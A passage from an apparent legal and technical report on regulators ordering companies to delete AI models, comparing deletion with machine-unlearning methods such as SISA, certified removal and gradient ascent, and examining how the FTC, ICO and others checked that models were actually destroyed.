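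Suppose the customer-service company launched a year before a competitor that waited for permission to use its data. The company earned $8 million that year and signed three-year contracts with its customers. If a regulator then makes it delete the model, it still has the $8 million, and probably most of the contracts if it can retrain quickly. The competitor that obeyed the law has to win those customers away from it.

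Defenders can answer that deletion can be combined with other remedies, since Chopra wanted fines as well and the Rite Aid order included a ban. But fines aren't always available, and the FTC has had more trouble recovering past profits since *AMG*. This complaint is compatible with Wilf-Townsend's, because a model's value and the gain from breaking the law are different amounts, so deletion can ruin a careless developer over a few documents and still leave a deliberate lawbreaker with the market it won.

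### Narrower remedies

American courts are supposed to make an injunction no broader than necessary to cure the harm, so Wilf-Townsend wants judges to compare deletion with its alternatives. They have many precedents to consider. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026), a guide to remedies for harms from social media and chatbots, draws on nearly 100, including FTC orders, public health litigation and civil rights settlements.

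The simplest alternative is to ban a particular use. If an employer uses software to reject older applicants, a court can forbid the discrimination and order new interviews. Unlike deleting the software, such an order also covers a manager who rejects older applicants by hand.

A court could also order the company to change the model's output with filters, or with fine-tuning that makes forbidden answers less likely. Another method, post-processing, adjusts a predictive model's results. For example, if a face recognition system produces more false matches for one group of people, its operator can require a higher similarity score before the system reports a match for that group. This reduces false matches, but the system will miss more of the people it is meant to find.

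Some proposals would make the company pay instead. Under a mandatory licence, a developer would pay a copyright owner each time its model produced something close enough to the owner's work. A court would have to set the threshold, and Wilf-Townsend asks whether it should be 90% identical or 80%. A court that wanted to discourage such outputs could set the fee above the owner's loss and leave the developer to work out how to prevent them. Training-data attribution, which Frazier and Lee also discuss, estimates how much particular training examples influenced an output. If the estimates were reliable, a court could base payments on influence rather than resemblance. A licence is a poor fit for privacy, because a patient whose records appear in a chatbot's answers usually wants the disclosures to stop rather than a fee for each one.

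Straub proposes releasing the data or algorithms for public use instead of destroying them. The company would lose its exclusive control and the public would keep the benefit. This might suit a weather model trained in breach of a contract. It would be a bad remedy for Everalbum, since anyone could then use a face recognition model built from its customers' photos.

Defenders of deletion reply that most of these remedies work only some of the time. Determined users can often get around filters and fine-tuning, and a company that keeps the weights can switch a filter off. Judges would have to choose between rival experts and supervise technical measures that change every few months. Wilf-Townsend concedes that deletion may sometimes be preferable just because it is easier to administer. Filters also leave the company with whatever the unlawful data added to the model, so they address harmful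 outputs better than unlawful gain. Machine unlearning, by contrast, tries to remove the data's contribution from the model itself.

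## The case for unlearning the data and keeping the model

Advocates of unlearning argue that removing the unlawful data's influence from a model benefits the public as much as deleting the model, at a lower cost. A company that destroys its model under an FTC order can usually train a new one on lawful data. If its engineers can instead change the old model into roughly what retraining would produce, destroying it mostly adds expense and delay.

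*AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023), written by four researchers at Amazon's cloud business, contains an early version of this proposal. It uses "model disgorgement" to mean eliminating both the improperly used data and its effects on a model. The company keeps the model, which is almost the opposite of the FTC's remedy. Amazon had an interest in the question, because the FTC's order against its subsidiary Ring came the same year. But the problem the proposal addresses is real. Training sets are too large for people to inspect every item, so unlawful data can get in despite careful controls, and retraining the largest models each time someone finds such data is too expensive.

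In the invented example from section 5, the customer-service company's unlawful conversations added $0.2 million to the model's value if they were like the rest, but deleting and retraining cost $10.2 million. With unlearning at an assumed cost of $100,000, the company would lose $0.3 million, which is the value the data had added plus the cost of removing it. If the unlawful conversations were the only Spanish ones, the unlearned model would serve Spanish speakers badly and the company would lose $15.1 million. The loss automatically rises with the data's contribution, so no judge has to put a price on the data, a step Kaminski warned about in a Jotwell review.

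Keeping the model also benefits customers. Achille and colleagues point out that retraining a model, even on the same data, can change its behaviour enough to disrupt software that depends on it. A clinic that relies on the model would probably notice a small adjustment to it less than a replacement.

However, unlearning doesn't recover what the company has already earned or take away its head start. It is also a weak deterrent by itself. If regulators catch one violation in four, a company that stands to gain $200,000 has a financial incentive to risk losing $300,000. Advocates therefore need to pair unlearning with a fine, which European regulators can impose for a first violation but the FTC often can't.

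Later writers have supported unlearning more cautiously. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes it as a possible way to handle harmful or copyrighted data that nobody caught before training. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, argue that it could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, but only if researchers and policymakers first close large technical and legal gaps. *Forget Me Not?*, by the lawyer Jevan Hutson with Whitney and Conrad, calls unlearning "an emerging tool" for meeting privacy law and proposes ways to use it in enforcement. Hutson had earlier co-written a defence of deletion.

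### Retraining from scratch

The most straightforward method is to remove the forget set from the training data and retrain the model from random weights, so that the forget set has no influence on the new weights. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) quotes 2020 draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, which said that a request to erase data might require this "or deleting the model altogether".

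Researchers also judge methods that take less computation against full retraining, but they can't just compare two sets of weights. Training starts from random numbers and takes the data in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) therefore require that training with a record and then unlearning it produce every possible model with the same probability as training without the record.

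### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a method called SISA to meet this definition without repeating all the training. The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated, and a company would use it as follows:

1. It splits the training data at random into equal parts called shards, say 20, with each record in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate sub-model on each shard and passes no information between them.
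3. Within each shard, it adds the data one slice at a time and saves the sub-model's weights before each new slice.
4. When a user sends a picture or a question, all 20 sub-models answer, and the most common answer wins.

To remove Jane's photo, the company finds its shard and slice, loads the weights it saved just before adding that slice, and retrains that shard's sub-model from there without the photo. The other 19 sub-models never used the photo. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) notes that sharding works with any kind of model, while slicing works only with those that learn incrementally, as neural networks do.

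Slicing saves less retraining than sharding. If Jane's photo is in the last slice, the company has little to retrain, but if it is in the first, the company has to retrain the whole sub-model. On average, slicing makes a single removal at most 1.5 times faster. The company also has to store a checkpoint for each slice, which comes to about 1,000 sets of weights with 20 shards of 50 slices each. It has to delete every checkpoint that it saved in Jane's shard after adding her photo.

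The savings from sharding disappear quickly as the number of deleted records grows. With *S* shards, a given record has a 1/*S* chance of being in a particular shard. If the company has to remove *K* records scattered at random, a shard escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

*S* × [1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*].

With 20 shards, this gives:

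| Records to remove together | Average number of shards to retrain | Share of all shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

Removing a hundred photos from a training set of millions would mean retraining almost everything. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly found that the method stops saving time once the number of deletion requests reaches about three times the number of shards.

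More shards would help. With 1,000 shards, 100 scattered records would fall in about 95 of them, less than a tenth. But each sub-model would then learn from only a thousandth of the data and make more mistakes. Even on simple tasks, Bourtoule and colleagues found that accuracy dropped by more than five percentage points when they used more than 20 shards.

SISA's results depended heavily on the task. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, it removed 8 records from a dataset of shopping histories 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 from a set of house-number photos 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a set of more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories, removing 39 records was only 1.36 times as fast. The share of pictures for which the right category was among the model's top five guesses fell by more than 19 percentage points, because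 each sub-model was trained on too few examples of each category. Starting from a network already trained on public pictures considerably reduced this loss of accuracy.

Researchers have since improved on SISA. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts it to remove a whole category of images from a classifier. Achille and colleagues describe SAFE, a system that attaches thousands of small sub-models to one shared network. In a test on seven image tasks, methods of this type could remove a record's influence with as little as 0.3% of the computation needed for full retraining, though with some loss of accuracy.

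Another system, ARCANE, starts with a network trained on data that nobody will ask to remove, and represents each category by the average of its pictures' embeddings. To forget a picture, the company removes its embedding from the average, using the same kind of formula that removes one number from a mean. This works because the picture never changed the network's weights.

### When the order covers every user

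FTC deletion orders usually cover models built with a whole group's data, not 100 scattered records. Everalbum's order covered the biometric information of all Ever users. If Everalbum had used SISA, mixing their faces at random with public images and training a sub-model on each of 20 shards, every shard would have contained thousands of users' faces. The company would still have had to retrain all 20 sub-models, so SISA would not have reduced the work.

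The company can avoid retraining, however, if it keeps the group's data separate from the start. Suppose Everalbum had put all of the Ever photos in four shards and only public images in the other sixteen. It could then have deleted four sub-models and combined the votes of the rest. Achille and colleagues recommend this arrangement for data that a company may have to give up all at once, such as pictures under a licence that expires.

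But sub-models work best when each shard contains a varied sample. If four shards hold only phone snapshots of friends and families, their sub-models may do badly on other pictures, and combining them with the rest may produce a worse system than ordinary training. Achille and colleagues suggest starting from a large "safe core" of data the company will never have to remove. Bourtoule and colleagues also considered grouping people by how likely they are to ask for deletion. They warned that this could make predictions less fair, since people in a group that a model treats badly have more reason to ask.

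The company also has to group the data before it trains the model. It can plan for a licence that ends in three years, but it is less likely to plan for a regulator's finding that its consent form was misleading. If it already suspects that some data is unlawful, it should leave that data out.

SISA's guarantee also depends on people choosing what to delete without looking at the model. Gupta and colleagues showed that it can fail when deletion requests are based on what the model reveals. If somebody worked out from the model's answers which people were in shard 1, and everyone else then had their data deleted, all the remaining records would be in one shard. A fresh random split would almost never produce that, so the result would differ from proper retraining. In tests on three image datasets, adding small amounts of noise defeated these attacks. The problem is smaller for an order like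 Everalbum's, because the FTC chose the records by their source rather than by studying the model.

### Certified removal

Certified removal changes the trained weights directly and puts a mathematical limit on how much evidence of the deleted record can remain. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, define it by comparing two procedures. In one, a company trains a model on a dataset *D* with training algorithm *A*, then uses a removal method *M* to take out the record *x*. In the other, it trains on *D* without *x*. The method achieves ε-certified removal if, for every dataset, every record and every set *T* of possible models,

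e^(−ε) ≤ P[*M*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *x*) is in *T*] / P[*A*(*D* without *x*) is in *T*] ≤ e^ε.

P means probability, and e is about 2.718. Removing the record must be about as likely to produce any given kind of model as never using the record, and ε (epsilon) sets how close the two probabilities must be. If ε is 0, they are identical, so the removal is exact. If ε is 0.1, they can differ by about 10%. If ε is 1, one can be 2.7 times the other. Then an inspector who began with even odds that the company had once used Jane's record could become at most 73% sure of it by studying the model. A looser version adds a second number, δ (delta), for a small probability that the limit fails.

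It isn't enough for the new weights to be close to those from retraining. Guo and colleagues describe a model in which one weight stays at exactly zero unless a particular record was in the training data. If a removal method leaves that weight at 0.0001, the model is almost identical to a retrained one, but anyone who sees the weight knows that the record was there.

Their method works on linear models, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and add up the results. With a suitable measure of error, plotting the error against the weights gives a bowl with a single lowest point, and training finds that point. Taking out a record moves the lowest point slightly. The method estimates the new position in a single step,

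*w*⁻ = *w** + *H*⁻¹Δ,

where *w** is the old weights, Δ is the removed record's contribution to the slope, and *H* describes the curvature of the bowl for the remaining data. The estimate is usually slightly wrong, and that error could reveal something about the record. The company therefore adds random noise when it first trains the model, enough to hide the error. Each further removal adds to the error, and once the total exceeds what the noise can hide, the company has to retrain from scratch.

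In one experiment, Guo and colleagues used a network trained on other pictures to turn a million photos of scenes into lists of features, then trained linear classifiers on those lists. A removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. Adding enough noise to allow more than 10,000 removals reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Unusual records were harder to remove. In a test with handwritten digits, oddly shaped 3s and 8s had changed the weights much more than typical ones.

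The guarantee covers linear models with bowl-shaped error, such as logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It also covers a linear layer on top of a deep network, if the company trained the network on public data that it will not have to remove. Everalbum could have used the guarantee if it had trained only that top layer on Ever photos. The guarantee does not cover removing data from the deep network, whose error has many low points instead of one. That problem is still largely unsolved. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, says that the accuracy and certifiability of most unlearning methods "remain poorly understood".

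Guo and colleagues allow one more case, in which the company trains the network with differential privacy, adding noise throughout training so that no single record can have much effect on the result. Achille and colleagues call this in many ways the "gold standard", because a company could answer a request about one person without changing the model. Bourtoule and colleagues object that each record's influence is small but never zero.

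Differential privacy is poorly suited to an order covering a whole user base. Under the standard calculation, the limit for a group is ε multiplied by the number of records. If ε is 0.1 for one photo, it is 10 for 100 photos. That guarantees almost nothing, because it allows an outcome to be about 22,000 (e^10) times as likely with the photos in the training data as without them. The noise that differential privacy adds also makes models less accurate, especially on rare cases and underrepresented groups.

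### Approximate methods for large language models

A large language model has too many weights for the calculation that Guo and colleagues use. For a model with 2.7 billion weights, *H* would contain about 7 quintillion numbers. Researchers instead continue training the model in a way that should reverse what it learned from the forget set.

The basic method is gradient ascent. As section 1 explained, ordinary training replaces each weight *w* with *w* − *ηg*, which reduces the error. Gradient ascent calculates the slope *g* on the forget set and replaces *w* with *w* + *ηg*, so the model gets worse at predicting that text. Engineers repeat the step until the model predicts the forget set no better than text it has never seen.

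Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, unlearned 32 passages at a time, each 200 tokens long. In their largest model, which had 2.7 billion weights, this took about 3.5 million times less computation than retraining, and average accuracy on nine standard tests fell only from 52.3% to 51.9%. The smallest model lost much of its ability to hold a conversation. Removing 128 passages at once damaged models of every size, but removing them in four batches of 32 did almost no harm. The damage also depended on the type of text. When eight passages were removed at a time, unlearning emails lowered a mid-sized model's score by 0.4 points on average, while unlearning patent documents lowered it by 4.5.

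Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because a model's error on a text can increase without limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that it often causes "catastrophic collapse", in which the model soon produces gibberish on every subject. Their alternative borrows from preference training, in which engineers show a model a better and a worse answer and adjust the weights to favour the better one. For unlearning, they treat each forget-set text as a worse answer and supply no better one. The training program then minimises the average over the forget set of

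(2/*β*) × log(1 + *r*^*β*),

where *r* is the probability that the current model gives to the text, divided by the probability that the original model gave to it, and *β* is a setting that the engineers choose. At the start, *r* is 1 and each step has the same strength as in gradient ascent. As the model forgets, *r* falls and the steps weaken. With *β* set to 1, a step has 18% of its original strength when the text is a tenth as likely as before, and 2% when it is a hundredth as likely. The training therefore slows down on text the model has already unlearned, instead of continuing to damage it.

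Zhang and colleagues tested this on a model that had learned the biographies of 200 invented authors. With earlier methods, it was hard to remove 10% of the authors without spoiling the model. The new method, combined with further training on the retain set, gave reasonable results even for 50%. That result matters for an order that covers a large share of a company's data, although 200 short biographies are much easier to remove than millions of customers' records.

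These methods take little compute and need no preparation before training, but they offer no guarantee like Guo and colleagues'. Experiments have to determine whether they remove information or only make it harder to extract.

### Filters do not count as unlearning

Output filters require very few resources, but they are the kind of suppression described in section 1 and leave the model's parameters unchanged. Marino and colleagues use "unlearning" only for methods that change the parameters, so they do not count output filters as unlearning.

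The title of *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses "unlearning" differently, for a technique that works at inference time, when a finished model produces its answers. A company ordered to "unlearn" data could therefore argue that a filter was enough. Requiring a change to the weights would not fully solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that train a model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. This changes the weights, but it may only teach the model to refuse.

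### What an order would have to contain

The FTC's usual wording already leaves room for exact unlearning. Everalbum could probably have kept a sub-model trained only on public images, because it would not have developed that sub-model "in whole or in part" with Ever users' data. The FTC might have objected, though, if engineers had used Ever photos to choose the settings for all the sub-models. Approximate unlearning, such as applying gradient ascent to an old model, still leaves the company with a model it developed partly with the unlawful data, however well the method worked. To accept that, the FTC would have to write an exception.

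The order would first have to identify the forget set, meaning the data to be unlearned. "All biometric information from Ever users" is clear if the company kept track of where each photo went, but the company can't unlearn photos it can't find. An order could require deletion of the whole model if the photos can't be found, so that a company with poor records would not get the cheaper remedy.

An unlearning order would also have to cover the original weights, earlier checkpoints and any models already fine-tuned from the original, because unlearning changes only one copy of the model. The company would have to destroy those files or unlearn the data from each of them separately, so it would still have to do much of the work that a deletion order requires.

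The hardest part of the order to write would be the standard for compliance. For exact methods, the order could require the company to retrain every affected sub-model from weights it saved before using the data. For certified removal, it could set ε and δ, and would need to specify whether they apply to one person's record or to the whole group's. For gradient ascent and similar methods, it would have to specify the tests, the passing scores and who runs the tests, and prohibit the company from using filters to pass. The order would also need a deadline, after which a company that had not met the standard would have to delete the model.

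No regulator appears to have issued an order that lets a company unlearn the data and keep the model. None of the FTC's eight model deletion orders offers unlearning as an alternative in its published terms or summaries. The X-Mode order came closest, with an option to de-identify the underlying location data instead. The EDPB's opinion on AI models accepts retraining as a possible fix but does not approve a particular unlearning method.

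The law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *Machine Unlearning* reported that unlearning had not yet appeared as a remedy in legal opinions, but said that courts might adopt it if it became affordable and practical. In July 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum (2025) brought together data protection authorities from around the world and technical experts to discuss how far information can be removed from a language model.

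## How regulators checked that models were deleted

The FTC's deletion orders have mostly relied on a company executive to swear that the affected models have been deleted. No regulator appears to have published an inspection confirming that a company destroyed a model under such an order. In the nearest equivalent, the UK's ICO (2020) examined Cambridge Analytica's servers and told Parliament that its own staff had ensured that data and models were safely destroyed where necessary.

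Other checks may have happened out of public view. The FTC does not normally publish the compliance reports that companies send it, and its staff can question a company without announcing it. In Marketplace's *What does it mean to “destroy” an algorithm?* (2022), an interviewer asked Kate Kaye, a journalist who covered AI for the website Protocol, how the FTC enforces these orders. "We don't really know," Kaye answered, except that companies have to report on their compliance.

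### What Everalbum had to send the FTC

The reporting duties in the Everalbum order, which became final in early May 2021, show how the procedure works.

| Deadline | What the company had to do |
|---|---|
| 10 days | Acknowledge under oath that it had received the order |
| 30 days | Swear that it had deleted the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts |
| 90 days | Swear that it had deleted the affected models, and the face embeddings of users who had not consented |
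| One year | Send a sworn report describing "in detail" whether and how it had complied with each part of the order |
| 10 days after any FTC request | Send further sworn reports or other information, and produce records for inspection |

The company had to make these statements under penalty of perjury, so an executive who knowingly lied would be committing a crime. It would not be a crime to trust engineers who turned out to be wrong, though the company would still have broken the order if a model survived. The oath gives the signer a good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't help anyone find a checkpoint that the whole company has forgotten.

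The FTC also kept several ways to check what Everalbum told it. Its staff could interview anyone connected with the company who agreed to talk, pose as customers or suppliers, and use the agency's ordinary powers to compel evidence. Staff posing as customers could learn about the product on sale, but not about a file on a backup drive. To find such a file, the FTC would probably need a record that mentioned it or an employee who knew about it.

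The order did not require an independent examiner, a list of the models or a log of the deletion. Everalbum had to keep "all records necessary to demonstrate full compliance", but only for five years each. If an engineer wrote a log when the models were due for deletion in August 2021, the company could throw it away in August 2026, even though the order normally runs until 2041.

The FTC asked for more detail about data in the case of WW and its children's weight-loss app, Kurbo. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), the companies had to describe how they had notified parents, state how many accounts they had notified, and confirm that they had destroyed the information from accounts without consent. The FTC could compare that number with the companies' user records. The Everalbum order did not require a similar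 count of models.

### The sentence in Paravision's report

Doug Aley, chief executive of Everalbum, which had changed its name to Paravision in September 2021, signed the company's one-year report on 5 May 2022. *Algorithmic Disgorgement*, by the law firm Mintz, dates the report to January 2022, but the published version can't be that early because it includes a form recording that somebody received the order on 28 April.

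The report is public because the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, urged the FTC in February 2021 to publish it so that people would not have to file freedom of information requests. The FTC agreed, citing "substantial public interest" in the deletion requirement, but reserved the right to remove trade secrets and other confidential business information. The group had been asking for years for such reports to be published, according to its *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* (2021).

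The main part of the report is ten pages long. Much of it repeats the text of the order, and only one sentence deals with the deletions. In it, Paravision wrote that it had "timely submitted written statements to the Commission confirming it deleted the data required" under the order's three deletion paragraphs. The third paragraph is about models, so "data" presumably includes them. Taken literally, though, the sentence means Aley swore only that the company had sent the FTC earlier statements, and any details are in those. The FTC had promised to publish the report but not the earlier statements, which do not appear to be public.

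The sentence does not give the number of models, their names or version numbers, or the date they were deleted. It does not describe how engineers erased the files or whether they searched backups, old checkpoints and models fine-tuned from the originals. A reader can't match a deletion to any of the versions described in the FTC's complaint, such as those of June 2018 and August 2019.

Paravision also did not mention copies outside the company, such as the one it had sent to a government laboratory or any that customers had installed on their own machines. The order did not clearly require it to get those back. The order did allow Paravision to keep a model because of a lawsuit or another legal duty, but the public cannot tell whether it did so, because the company had to disclose that in the unpublished statements.

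The company answered in one sentence, although the order asked for a description "in detail". By comparison, it attached about thirty signed forms to prove that staff had received a copy of the order. If FTC staff were dissatisfied, they could have demanded more information within ten days. There is no public sign that they did, but such a demand would not necessarily have been made public.

Paravision also made a more informative statement in the report, swearing twice that the technology it "sells was not trained on any Covered Information" from the Ever app, a term that includes photos and face embeddings. It said that it used only public datasets, pictures of employees who had consented in writing, and images bought from suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area whose contracts required them to obtain consent. If this is true, Paravision had replaced the August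 2019 model in its products by May 2022. An executive who swore to this falsely would be taking a serious risk, because former engineers would know it was false.

But the statement covers only what Paravision was selling at the time, not models in storage or on customers' machines. "Trained" is also narrower than "developed", the word in the order. Engineers could have used Ever photos to select a new model, or trained one on an old model's outputs, without making the statement false, though nothing suggests that they did either.

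Paravision's report said it had closed the Ever app on 30 September 2020, about nine months before the order. The gap was just over seven months, a harmless mistake that anyone can spot because both dates are public. The report's sentence about the deletions contains no fact that an outsider could check in this way.

### Clarifai's assurances

Clarifai, which received OkCupid users' photos in 2014, gave even less information about its models. But it was under less obligation to do so, because the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing or ordered it to delete anything.

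Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the data, according to a document described in Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*. The data included three million photos. On 16 April the company told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. The public evidence that the models were deleted is therefore her office's account of what Clarifai told it. Clarifai did not respond when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted and how long they had been in use.

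The second question matters because Clarifai had the photos for about twelve years. If it trained a model on them soon after they arrived, it had time to sell services based on that model and build several later models from it. Clarifai told Trahan's office that it had not shared the data with third parties, but that does not rule out sharing a model. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) points out that licensed or derived models might still exist elsewhere.

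If Paravision's statements were false, the FTC could demand records within ten days and seek a penalty for breaking the order. It has no such order against Clarifai. Its settlement with OkCupid and Match would help little, because it includes no continuing compliance programme, as the law firm Venable noted. The FTC also showed little interest in pursuing the matter. After Trahan criticised the settlement, an FTC spokesperson called the issue "completely baseless".

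Still, Clarifai deleted the photos, and by its own account the models, without being ordered to. Public attention and questions from Congress may have been enough to prompt the deletion. The company may also have lost very little, since models built on photos from 2014 could have been obsolete by 2026.

### Cambridge Analytica's certificates

Cambridge Analytica's confirmation of deletion proved seriously incomplete. After newspapers reported on the company's use of Facebook data in December 2015, Facebook told it to delete everything derived from the platform. In January 2016 Cambridge Analytica confirmed that it had deleted "the data we received from Dr Kogan". Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica 'Retained Facebook Data Derivatives'* noted that this was narrower than Facebook's request. The statement would be true even if the company had kept a model built from Kogan's data.

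Cambridge Analytica did not certify that it had deleted the derived material until April 2017. Former employees said it had kept its models in a "hidden corner" of a server until an audit in March 2017, which followed questions from an Observer journalist. According to Engadget's *Cambridge Analytica Facebook data models survived until 2017* (2018), the company denied having a "secret cache". It said its search for derived material began after the first deletion and was a "lengthy process". Even by that account, it still had such material more than a year after the first confirmation, a period that included the 2016 US presidential election.

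The later certificates were also doubtful. In July 2018 the ICO said that its evidence "potentially brings into question the accuracy of the deletion certificates", as quoted in The Register's *Brit privacy watchdog reports on political data harvests* (2018). Phillips likewise found that copies remained after Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's affiliate SCL Elections had certified deletion.

Facebook received these assurances but had no power to search anyone's servers. The ICO did, and its investigators reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents, some seized under warrant and some handed over voluntarily. They also interviewed witnesses and reconstructed how the company had processed people's data. Several of the seized devices were encrypted or damaged.

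The search showed how far data can spread before a regulator investigates. In a letter to Parliament in October 2020, the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported finding data that seemed to have come from Kogan's company and Cambridge Analytica in many places, including individuals' Gmail accounts. There was evidence that it had been shared with staff at two universities and another company. Investigators could not always tell whether a particular file came from Kogan's app.

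Denham wrote that the ICO had begun returning the seized material to the administrators of the SCL companies, and that where necessary her team had "ensured that any data, models and derivatives are safely destroyed". The ICO was also arranging for its forensic contractor to destroy equipment that no longer had an owner to claim it. This is much better evidence than a letter from the company, because the ICO had the machines. But Denham did not describe the models or the method of destruction, and the ICO could destroy only the copies it had.

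For copies held by other people, the ICO went back to relying on certificates. It required those it had contacted during the investigation to certify that they had deleted their data. It also received confirmation that AggregateIQ, a company associated with Cambridge Analytica, had deleted UK data covered by an enforcement notice. This confirmation came when Canadian authorities finished their own investigation, so they may have checked the deletion, but Denham's letter does not describe a check.

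The wording of the first confirmation to Facebook is a reason to read Paravision's sentence about "data" carefully. Unlike that confirmation, however, Paravision's referred to a specific paragraph of an order that explicitly covered models, which would have made it harder for a company to mislead the FTC. Regulators could remove the ambiguity by making companies list the models they destroyed.

### Rite Aid's assessor and its bankruptcies

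Rite Aid had to hire an independent assessor to review its information security programme, meaning how the company protected personal information and supervised the vendors that handled it. An assessor might come across old face images during that review, but according to the FTC's summary of the order, the assessments did not extend to the deletion of models.

Rite Aid had to confirm the deletion to the FTC in writing, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI governance and biometric privacy takeaways from the FTC'S Rite Aid settlement*. Its chief executive also had to certify every year that the company was complying with the whole order. Both statements came from the company, so neither was an outside check.

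According to *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (Provance and Leyva, 2024), Rite Aid had to give the FTC a list of the third parties that had received biometric or other personal information from it. This less prominent duty may have been more useful, because FTC staff could ask each one whether it had been told to delete and what it had done. No public document shows whether they did.

Rite Aid's bankruptcy first delayed the order and then left little of the company to supervise. The company was already in bankruptcy when it settled in December 2023, so the settlement needed a bankruptcy court's approval as well as a district court's. The district court entered the order on 26 February 2024, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. The HIPAA Journal reported that Rite Aid had 45 days to delete its images and 60 days to contact third parties. If those periods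 began when the district court entered the order, both ended in April 2024.

Rite Aid filed for bankruptcy again in May 2025. It sold substantially all of its assets (Paul, Weiss, *Rite Aid Emerges From Chapter 11*) and closed every store (Fox Business, *Rite Aid closes down all remaining stores after bankruptcy*). What remained of the company left bankruptcy on 31 December 2025 (Paul, Weiss, *Restructuring Department Bulletin*, 2026).

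The bankruptcy does not explain a missing confirmation, because the deletion deadlines had passed about a year before the second filing. It matters more for later supervision. The annual certificates depend on a chief executive who can find out what the company did in 2024, and many of the people who knew have probably left. The five-year ban on face recognition, which would run until early 2029, has no stores left to apply to, but any model that a vendor kept would still work.

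Rite Aid's history also shows the risk of orders that depend on a company's own records. In 2010 the company agreed to an FTC order that required a security programme and documents proving compliance. The FTC did not investigate Rite Aid's compliance until 2020, the year Reuters reported on the company's use of face recognition. The agency later alleged that Rite Aid had done many of its vendor security assessments orally and had no paperwork to support them. Provance and Leyva note that the 2023 settlement did not include a fine, although the FTC had accused the company of breaking the earlier order.

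### Clearview, Alipay and the lack of penalties

European regulators ordered Clearview to delete data, not models, but France penalized the company for failing to prove that it had complied. The 2023 penalty was €5.2 million, equal to 52 days of delay at the daily rate France had threatened. The French regulator did not have to find a French resident's photo on Clearview's servers to impose it.

That is the reverse of the FTC's cases, where a company files a brief statement and the agency has to find a reason to doubt it. But the threat of daily payments did not obviously work. Clearview does not appear to have publicly confirmed that it erased the data of people in France or Italy. Meanwhile, the British order was going through appeals.

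Even less is known about Alipay, because neither the company nor South Korea's PIPC appears to have published confirmation that the scoring model was deleted. The PIPC may well have received confirmation privately. Its demand for follow-up audits of DeepSeek shows that it was willing to ask for more than a company's own assurance.

There also seems to be no public report like Paravision's from the other companies that the FTC ordered to delete models, including WW, Edmodo, Ring, X-Mode and Avast. They may still have sent reports to the FTC. Paravision's report in the Everalbum case probably became public only because the World Privacy Forum wrote to the agency.

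The FTC can punish companies that break its orders. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order. But no regulator is known to have penalised a company for falsely claiming to have deleted a model. British authorities prosecuted SCL Elections, which was fined £18,000, but for failing to comply with an enforcement notice, not for a false certificate.

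The absence of such a case is weak evidence that companies obeyed. A copy of a model kept on a private server causes no visible harm for customers to complain about, so a regulator that relies on sworn statements is unlikely to hear of it unless an employee comes forward. Former employees of Cambridge Analytica did come forward, but to a newspaper, and by then the company said it had deleted the models.

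## What technical evidence could show that a model is gone

No technical test can prove that a company has destroyed every copy of a model. A model's weights are an ordinary computer file, and copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Even if an inspector finds no copy on a server, a former employee or a customer may still have one. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) points out that nobody can prove the deletion of ordinary encrypted data, because whoever received it could have copied it first. The paper shows that deletion can be proved for information encoded in quantum states, which in general cannot be copied. Companies, however, store and run their models on ordinary hardware.

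Technical evidence can still narrow down where a copy might be, and it can help show whether the company's current product descends from the model it was ordered to destroy. Evidence about the current product may matter more to a regulator, because a company gains little from a hidden model it never uses.

### Listing the files before deleting them

An inspector first has to know which models existed. Before deleting anything, the company can list every version, checkpoint and fine-tuned model, and record a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the file. The same file always produces the same string, changing even one weight produces a different string, and nobody can work out the weights from the string. The regulator can therefore keep the hashes after the models are gone. If a file later turns up on a backup drive, an inspector can hash it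 and check whether that hash is on the list.

A trusted timestamp can show that the list existed before a certain time, as *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains, so the company can't quietly replace it with a shorter one. But a timestamp doesn't show that the list was complete. Hashes also miss altered copies, because changing one weight very slightly produces a new hash while the model works equally well.

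Hashes can also identify the model behind a service. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes secure hardware that hashes the weights at startup and signs the result, so that a regulator can check which model produced an answer. A company that ran its service on this hardware could show that the service was not using any file on the list. However, a fine-tuned copy that the company had left off the list would still pass the check.

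### Erasing a machine

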